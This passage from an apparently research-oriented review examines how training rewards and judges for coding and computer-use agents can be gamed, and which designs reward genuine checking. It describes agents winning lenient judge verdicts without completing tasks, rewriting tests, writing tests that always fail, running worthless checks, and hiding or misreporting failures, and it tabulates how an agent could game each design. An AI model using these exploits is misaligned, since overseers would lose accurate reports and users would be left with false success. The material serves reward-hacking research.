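With CUAJudge, an earlier judge that reads many screenshots at once, the scripts confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement. CUAJudge was stricter than the scripts at the start of training but far more lenient by the end. The agent had evidently learned to get favorable judgments without completing the task.

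The scripts are not always right either. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, a strong judge disagreed with the grading rules on 71. A person who reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from the judge sided with the judge more often. Some of the unconfirmed gains may therefore be real, but script errors are unlikely to explain a 25-point difference.

SeekJudge separates the search for evidence from the reading of it. It first turns the attempt into a short written timeline that records what each action hit and what changed on the screen. One component then checks the timeline for gaps and generates questions about individual screenshots, which another component answers. In the Save example, one question could be whether the screen after the last click still shows a dialog. SeekJudge scores the whole attempt, estimates how reliable the evidence for success and for failure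 is, and sorts each step into one of nine classes, three of which count as harmful.

A judge's acceptances seem to be more reliable when it reads one screenshot at a time. Wan and colleagues took 123 cases in which a single screenshot was enough to decide the outcome and added other screenshots from the same attempt. The share of CUAJudge's acceptances that were correct fell from 56% to 45%, even though the decisive screenshot was always included. Adding meaningless images didn't cause a similar drop, so the length of the record wasn't the cause.

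Agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded slightly more often on new tasks than agents trained with the grading scripts, by an average of 3.3 points with a standard error of 1.15. Most of the gain came from one of the two models, and each group of tasks had only 12 to 24 test tasks. SeekJudge still relied partly on the scripts, because Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 script-graded attempts to convert its ratings into a reward. In one group of tasks, though, it beat the scripts even without that step.

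### A judge that inspects the final state

SeekJudge can't find evidence that is missing from the screenshots, such as the contents of a saved file. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that can use the computer after the agent has finished. A judge model lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If it can't decide whether the agent succeeded, it sends the unresolved conditions to a second model, the probe, which looks for evidence on the live computer. The judge can call the probe up to twice.

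For the Save example, the judge might have the probe open the folder and look for the letter. The precision of the request matters. In one case, the judge had to check whether the agent had turned off a presentation setting. VeriCUA told the probe which menu contained the setting, and the probe found it in two steps. Another judge named only the setting, and the probe gave up after nine steps.

The judge learned from experience when to use the probe. It received the highest reward for a correct verdict reached without the probe, but also a larger penalty for a wrong verdict reached without it. This gives the judge a direct incentive to look again when the evidence is insufficient, whereas an outcome reward gives the agent that incentive only indirectly.

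Each finished attempt could be used for only one round of training, because inspecting the computer changes its state and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate it. Wang and colleagues therefore compared rewards across different attempts instead of using GRPO, which would have required several verdicts on the same attempt.

The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the grading scripts in 82.0% of cases on OSWorld, 77.5% on phone tasks and 62.8% on web tasks, an average of 74.1%. Untrained judges in the same set-up averaged at most 69.6%, even with much larger models. On OSWorld, GPT-5.4 did almost as well, at 81.9%, but its probe used more than twice as many tokens. Without the probe, which gave it access to the live computer, the trained judge's agreement on OSWorld was only 74.1%.

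Wang and colleagues then used VeriCUA's verdicts to train an agent. During this training, VeriCUA agreed with the scripts in 81.4% of cases, compared with 77.8% for its untrained version. Its false-negative rate, which measures the successes it missed, was 4.6%, compared with 10.0% for the untrained version.

These figures also limit how well VeriCUA could have detected false success. It disagreed with the scripts in 18.6% of cases, and missed successes account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that. If every verdict was either success or failure, then in at least 14.0% of all attempts, VeriCUA accepted a result that the scripts marked as a failure. About one training attempt in seven would then have earned a reward despite failing the scripts' check.

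After training with rewards from the better verifier, the agent solved 47.1% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.9% before training. With rewards from the untrained judge, it solved 45.7%. The difference between the two is four tasks (132 versus 128), which could easily be chance. On the 74 tasks that involved several applications, which the agent hadn't trained on, it solved 17, compared with 13 before training and 15 with the untrained judge. Solving a task once in four attempts also doesn't mean that the agent could tell which attempt had worked.

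### The limits of a sound final reward

Suppose the login grader is perfect, accepting every correct repair and rejecting everything else. An agent that special-cases or rewrites the tests now scores 0. But an agent that can't fix the bug still scores 0 whether or not it admits this. VeriCUA's training reward also gives no credit for admitting failure, since it is 1 for a verdict of success and 0 for anything else.

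A grader that is harder to game may still encourage checking indirectly. Once shortcuts stop working, the agent can pass only by doing the task, so checks that improve its work become more useful than trying to game the grader. But the earlier conditions still apply, so an agent that can't fix the errors it finds has no more reason to check than before.

The experiments with monitors and judges don't show whether this happens. They measured how often agents copied solutions, replaced test functions and completed tasks, but not how often the agents tested their work or whether they reported failures truthfully. A model could stop replacing its tests and stop running them, and its hacking rate would still fall to zero.

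*OSReward* goes a little further by having its human labellers fail any attempt in which the agent gave an answer it hadn't obtained or verified through the computer, even if the answer was right. A reward based on this rule would give no credit for lucky guesses, so the agent would have a reason to look things up. But the grader would then have to judge how the agent reached its answer as well as whether it was correct. To do that, it would again depend on the record of the attempt, which the models in the same study often misread.

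## Training designs that reward genuine checks

A small bonus for each test run would reward checking directly, but an agent could collect it by running worthless tests. Several designs from 2026 therefore try to reward what a check reveals.

### A bonus for every test

A student project at Stanford shows how badly simple bonuses can go wrong. The students trained a tiny controller, with about 6,700 parameters, to direct an unmodified coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At each step the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. The students compared three rewards:

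- an outcome reward of 1 for stopping when the visible tests passed
- a cost-aware reward, which subtracted a charge for tokens and test runs
- a shaped reward, which added eight bonuses and penalties to the outcome reward, including 0.02 for the first test run after an edit, 0.05 for a valid new test and 0.10 for a new test that caught an existing bug

All five training runs with the shaped reward produced controllers that solved none of the 29 test problems. These controllers spent 31% of their actions running tests, compared with 8% under the cost-aware reward, and their attempts averaged 14.5 of the 20 steps allowed, compared with 5.2. In four of the five runs, the controller solved most problems early in training before its performance collapsed. Stopping could earn the reward of 1, but it also ended the bonuses, so the controller learned to avoid stopping. The bonus for catching an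 existing bug may have made this worse, because a new test can earn it only while the bug is still there.

The project tested one small set of bonuses in very short training runs, so it doesn't prove that every such bonus fails. Its results don't support outcome rewards either, because the controllers trained on the outcome and cost-aware rewards solved 73.6% and 78.2% of the problems, while the coding model alone solved 79.3% with a single call.

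### Three tests for one repair

Suppose an agent changes the login function to refuse an empty password and writes three tests. Running each test on the old and new code gives these results.

| Test | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with the right password | passes | passes |
| Call the login function by a misspelled name | fails | fails |
| Submit an empty password and expect a refusal | fails | passes |

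A bonus for running tests rewards all three tests equally, but only the empty-password test gives evidence that the fix worked. The ordinary login test shows that the edit didn't break something else, and the misspelled call shows nothing about the login.

It is still not enough for a test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The empty-password test would also pass if a patch refused every password. To find out whether a test distinguishes good repairs from bad ones, a training program has to run it on some bad repairs.

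### An agent trained to write tests

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a reward on this principle in *EXECCRITIC*. They split the work between a test agent and a repair agent, both based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The test agent reads the issue and the buggy code, and has up to five tries to write a test that fails on that code. It never sees the repair agent's patch, so its test is less likely to repeat the patch's mistakes.

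The harness then freezes the test and runs it on the repair agent's patch. If the patch passes, the harness submits it. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the code up to five times, but it can't change the test.

During training, the test agent's reward depends on material hidden from it, namely the project's own repair and up to eight other patches that the official tests have labelled right or wrong. The agent receives −0.2 if it never submits a valid test, and 0 if its test passes on the buggy code or fails on the project's repair. A test that gets both of these right earns more according to how well it sorts the other patches, measured by

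BA = ½ × (share of right patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

The reward is 0.2 if this balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1 if every patch is sorted correctly. An attempt gets half its reward if it takes over eight more turns than the shortest attempt at the same reward level.

Suppose there are four correct and four incorrect patches for the login bug. The empty-password test passes all the correct patches but fails only two of the incorrect ones. It misses one that rejects every password and one that accepts a null password, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and its reward is 0.2. If the agent adds an ordinary login and a null password to the test, it can classify all eight patches correctly and receive a reward of 1. Running the original test ten times would not increase the reward.

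Before training, the agent wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the project's repair for 22.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Imitating 5,000 attempts by a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Doubling the number of examples to 10,000 brought no improvement. But in a run that skipped the examples, the reward stayed low, probably because the agent wrote too few useful tests for training to reinforce.

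The skill transferred unevenly to other programming languages. After training only on Python projects, the agent succeeded on 66.7% of Rust tasks but 2.4% of Java tasks.

### Whether better tests produce better repairs

Tao and colleagues then gave the repair agent tests from different sources, before and after its own training. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved.

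| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The repair agent did 3.9 points worse with tests from the untrained agent. It writes its first patch before it sees any test result, so a test can change the outcome only by prompting a revision. Apart from random variation, the loss must therefore mean that false alarms led the agent to break correct patches more often than it fixed faulty ones. With tests from the trained agent, the same repair agent gained 2.9 points.

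This is some of the most direct evidence that the value of checking depends on the quality of the check. Under the earlier model, an agent with poor tests would learn to ignore them, but might learn to rely on them if the tests improved first. *EXECCRITIC* can't confirm this because its harness always runs the test, much as in the automatic testing described earlier, so the repair agent never has to decide whether to check.

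The repair agent's reward was also designed to discourage careless first attempts. The agent received 1 for a patch that passed the training test and the full official tests after a revision, and 1.5 if its first patch passed them. Without this bonus, an agent loses nothing by submitting a careless patch and using the test to find its faults. An agent trained without the bonus solved 66.4% of tasks at the first attempt and 71.4% after revisions, compared with 68.3% and 72.6% for one trained with it. These differences are small, and the averages come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training.

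Training didn't teach the repair agent to recognise bad tests. Tests from the untrained test agent still lowered its score by 3.7 points, nearly as much as before training. This is probably because its training feedback came from a single official test per task, which gave it little practice in questioning a failure. When Tao and colleagues trained it on generated tests instead, it did slightly worse overall, solving 70.9% of tasks. In that setup, the reward was only 0.1 for a correct patch that a bad test rejected.

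### Audits that change nothing

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both the patch and the test. They first examined what an untrained agent does when told to audit its own work. After submitting a patch, the agent went through up to three passes in which it could reread the code, run tests and revise. Between 78% and 85% of these passes changed no code.

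Some of the patches needed no change. But the agent solved only 36.8% of the 500 tasks, so at least two-fifths of all passes must have left the code unchanged on a task that the agent failed. A single attempt solved 37.8%, and the procedure used 4.6 times as many steps.

A different search, still without training, used more demanding checks. It ran each bug-reproduction script on both the original and patched code, and gave no credit to a script that passed on both. It also ran the project's tests, confirmed that the changed lines ran, and tried different locations and approaches. This search solved 52.8% of tasks, compared with 46.8% for eight independent attempts, and used less than half as many steps. The reward that the researchers later used for training did not include the no-credit rule for scripts that passed on both versions.

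Mohsin and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 5,061 weighted attempts at 230 tasks. An attempt had a base weight of 1 if the official tests confirmed its patch and the search had selected it or scored it highly, and 0.6 or 0.25 if the evidence was weaker. Exploring new locations, recovering from mistakes and finishing in fewer than 120 steps all raised the weight. For example, an attempt with a base weight of 1, an exploration score of 0.5 and 60 steps had a final weight of 1 × 1.5 × 1.25, or 1.875. This stage taught the model to imitate good searches but never rewarded a test for rejecting a wrong patch.

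### Rewarding a test for the wrong patches it rejects

Reinforcement learning supplied the missing incentive. The model made six attempts at each task, producing a patch and a test each time, and received the reward

R = 3C + V + 0.4E + 0.2P

C is 1 if the patch passes the official tests and 0 otherwise. E and P are small terms for editing the right place and reproducing the bug first. V scores the test:

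V = share of wrong patches detected + 0.5 if all are detected + h

A program creates the wrong patches by introducing small faults into the agent's patch, using fixed rules for some and another model for others. It adds the failed patches from the other five attempts, then keeps only the patches that the official tests reject. The term h is −0.5 if the agent's test accepts its own wrong patch, −0.25 if it rejects its own correct patch, and 0 if it judges the patch correctly.

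Suppose two agents submit the same login patch, which still accepts a null password. The first agent's test tries only an empty password. It detects half of the wrong patches and accepts the agent's own patch, so V is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The second agent's test also tries a null password. It detects every wrong patch and rejects the agent's own, so V is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An outcome reward gives both agents 0. Under V, the second agent gets a higher reward even though it failed to repair the bug, which addresses the earlier problem of detection without repair. GRPO can also learn from a group in which every patch fails, as long as the tests differ in quality.

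The weights ensure that any correct attempt earns more than any incorrect one, so a good test can't make up for a bad patch. But the formula appears to leave a loophole for a test that runs the patched lines and then always fails. Such a test would detect every wrong patch. It would earn the full 1.5 alongside a wrong patch and 1.25 alongside a right one, more than the 0.75 earned by a genuine test that detects three-quarters of the wrong patches.

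The trained model evidently didn't adopt this trick. On a fixed set of patches, its tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 73.0% before reinforcement learning, and accepted 80.0% of the right ones, up from 72.0%. The researchers had to block a related shortcut by not counting crashes as detections. When crashes counted, the share of tasks solved fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

### How much the test reward added

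The most useful comparison is between several training runs that start from the same imitation-trained model and use the same tasks and number of attempts. Precision is the share of patches accepted by the agent's tests that were correct. All figures are for 270 tasks that were held out from training, though the researchers had used them in their original study of failures.

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Precision of the tests |
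|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for a correct patch | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Also a reward for the test | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Also extra credit for useful assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding only correct patches improved the agent's judgement somewhat. On the fixed collection, it increased the rejection of wrong patches from 73% to 78%, about a third of the improvement from the full reward. This suggests that an outcome reward can strengthen useful checks, but less effectively than a reward for the checks themselves.

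The effect on repairs is less certain. The agent trained with the full reward solved 3.4 percentage points more tasks than the one trained with the reward for correct patches, a difference of about nine tasks out of 270. When Mohsin and colleagues reduced the weight on correctness, precision rose further, to 43.2%, but the share of tasks solved fell to 38.9%. Training for better tests can therefore lead to worse repairs.

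Assertions that catch the same fault share the credit for detecting it. If two assertions catch the same wrong patch, each gets half the credit, so repeating an existing assertion earns little extra. Training then reinforces the tokens of the useful assertions more strongly. Spreading the same amount of credit evenly over all assertions lowered precision to 38.0%, and assigning it at random lowered it to 31.5%.

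Counting test runs would have missed most of this change, because the agent already ran tests in 92.1% of its attempts before this training. Its median test went from no assertions to 11, while shrinking from 42 lines to 33. The improved tests rejected 91% of wrong patches made with the rules used in training, but only 74% of patches with natural mistakes from other sources.

### Forecasting what a check will show

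Another approach rewards an agent for knowing what a check will show. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a forecast before every action. The agent predicts whether the check will pass, fail or give no result, and whether the command will exit without an error. It also labels the forecast "trust" or "abstain". For example, it might forecast that an empty-password test will fail because the agent hasn't repaired the login function yet.

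A program compares the forecast with what actually happens. Training uses the result to correct the forecast directly, and also scores the agent's decision to trust or abstain. When a check gives a clear pass or fail, the score is

- +0.05 for trusting a correct forecast
- −0.0625 for trusting a wrong forecast
- −0.02 for abstaining

An agent that correctly forecasts a crash scores 0. For each check, the training program adds up the scores from that point onwards. It then compares this total with the totals for other checks where the agent made the same forecast, across its attempts at the same task. The program uses the difference to adjust the credit for that step, in addition to the usual credit for the final result.

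These numbers determine how confident an agent must be to trust a forecast. If a forecast is right with probability q, trusting it has an expected score of 0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q). This score is positive when q is above 55.6%, but trusting the forecast is better than abstaining whenever q is above 37.8%. An agent that maximizes its expected score will therefore trust some forecasts that are more likely to be wrong than right. Under VeriGUI's asymmetric reward, by comparison, the agent needed two-thirds confidence to report success.

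During reinforcement learning, the largest model's forecasts improved from 44% to 69% correct, and agents trusted their forecasts twice as often. The increase in trust needn't reflect better self-knowledge, because even at 44%, trusting every forecast would have scored better than always abstaining. But the paper also reports that abstentions became concentrated on uncertain checks, which is better evidence that the agent learned when to doubt itself.

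The agents also solved more tasks. The table gives the share solved on SWE-bench Verified for three sizes of model.

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Outcome reward, with a written summary of past steps | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Forecasts without step scores | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Forecasts with step scores | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

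At 32B, about half of the 6.2-point improvement over the outcome reward came without any score for trusting or abstaining, so learning to predict the results of actions may be useful in itself. The published standard errors cover repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. At 7B, even the variation between evaluations is large enough to make the 1.8 points from step scores uncertain.

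### What forecast scores encourage

Ge and colleagues reward correct forecasts, so an agent can expect the most reward from checks with predictable results. But a check is most informative when the agent doesn't know how it will turn out. An agent that has just run a passing test can run it again, forecast another pass and expect a reward of 0.05. Comparing steps within a task reduces the reward for habits that all attempts share, but the scoring rule doesn't distinguish a new check from a repeated one.

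The researchers did close another loophole, in which an agent could forecast "no result" and then make the forecast come true by disguising the test command so that the check gave no readable result. They gave that forecast no positive score. They also kept the tests that decided the final reward in a fresh container. A monitor flagged 2,442 commands that touched test files during training, and the researchers found no reward hacking among them.

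After training, the agent also uses its forecasts to choose actions. When it abstains or predicts a failure, it proposes three alternatives and carries out the one with the most favourable forecast. This improved the results by 1.4 points at 7B, 2.4 at 14B and 0.6 at 32B. But it also leads the agent to favour checks it expects to pass. Before a repair, the best test is often one that should fail, and the agent may replace it with something less informative.

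### Credit for intermediate steps in successful attempts

Rather than adding a reward for checks, a developer can withhold credit from poor steps. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a method that multiplies an attempt's advantage at each step by a weight w between −1 and 1, but only if the attempt did better than the others in its group:

Advantage of a step = w·A if A is positive, and A otherwise

A weight of 1 leaves the credit unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative weight discourages the step even though the attempt succeeded. The developers lower the weight for malformed commands, invalid tool names, repeated or failed tool calls, and attempts that run out of turns.

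In the earlier group of eight login attempts, each success had an advantage of +0.775. If the agent wrote a good test in one successful attempt and then ran it twice for no reason, the method could leave +0.775 for the good test and give the repetition a weight of zero. In a failed attempt, every step keeps its advantage of −1.291, including a good test that found the bug. The method therefore reduces wasted steps but doesn't protect useful checks whose results the agent couldn't use.

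Applying the weights only to successful attempts preserves the penalty for failure and prevents an agent from earning credit for tidy steps that don't lead to success, the problem that ruined the shaped rewards in the Stanford project. Much still depends on how the detector classifies a failing test. If it treats the error code as a failed tool call, it could remove credit from the most useful check in the attempt. An agent also has good reason to rerun the same test after an edit.

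The published reward curves cover the whole training method. They don't show how much these weights contributed, or whether agents checked their work more.

### Rewarding an honest account of failure

None of these designs rewards an agent for telling the user about a fault it can't repair. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to reward such honesty separately. After the model gives its normal answer, they prompt it for a *confession*, a full account of where it did and didn't follow its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

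An agent that knows its login patch still accepts a null password can earn credit for reporting the fault even if it fails the task. If the developer instead subtracted points from the task reward for every fault the agent admitted, the agent would have a reason to hide faults.

OpenAI's researchers tested confessions on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, in situations that included reward hacking and ignored instructions. When the model misbehaved or left something out of its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made confessions modestly more honest. The method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a lie that would convince the grader. This is plausible for an obvious hack, such as replacing a test, but less so when the grader can't independently find out what happened.

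A confession also can't reveal faults the agent doesn't know about. An agent that never tried a null password can honestly report that it knows of no fault. Because the confession doesn't change the reward for the task, it gives the agent little reason to run another test. Asking which requirements the agent tested and what each test showed would be more informative, since the grader could compare the answers with the log.

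The later evaluations of released models, described above, don't settle how well confessions work, because AISI asked models from several developers its own questions about cheating, and OpenAI changed so many parts of its training that the drop in false claims can't be attributed to confessions.

### What each design needs and how an agent could game it

The designs reward different parts of a check, and they need different information during training.

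| Design | What it rewards | What training needs | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses for testing (Stanford student project) | running tests and writing new ones | a record of actions and test results | keep testing and never finish |
| Tao and colleagues | tests that sort right patches from wrong ones | the project's repair and labelled patches | test details that happen to separate those few patches |
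| Mohsin and colleagues | correct patches, and tests that detect wrong ones | official tests and a supply of wrong patches | write tests that reject nearly everything |
| Ge and colleagues | solved tasks and correct forecasts | a program that can read the result of each check | run checks with obvious results |
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | successful attempts, with less credit for faulty steps | a detector of faulty steps | waste steps in ways the detector misses |
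| OpenAI's confessions | an honest account of the work | a grader that can judge the account | give a vague account that is hard to disprove |

Rewarding tests for telling correct patches from wrong ones comes closest to the definition of a genuine check, because a test earns credit only if it would have failed on faulty work. This design is also the most demanding, since the training program must already know which patches are right. If the official tests accept some wrong patches, as Rajan found, a test agent trained on the resulting labels would lose credit for correctly rejecting those patches.

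Forecast scores avoid this dependence, because running the command is enough to show whether the forecast was right. But they don't measure whether the check was worth running. A developer could combine the two approaches by rewarding forecasts only for checks that distinguish the buggy code from a known repair. Rerunning an uninformative test would then earn no reward, however well the agent predicted its result.

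The same principle could apply to computer use. To train an agent to check whether clicking Save worked, developers could prepare two copies of the desktop, one with the letter on disk and one without it, and reward the agent only if its check gives the right answer on both. Opening the folder would pass this test, but looking at the open document would fail if it looked the same in both copies. Like the coding designs, this would teach the agent which checks are informative. It wouldn't teach the agent when a check is worth the extra steps unless the training also included saves that almost never fail and a penalty for checking.
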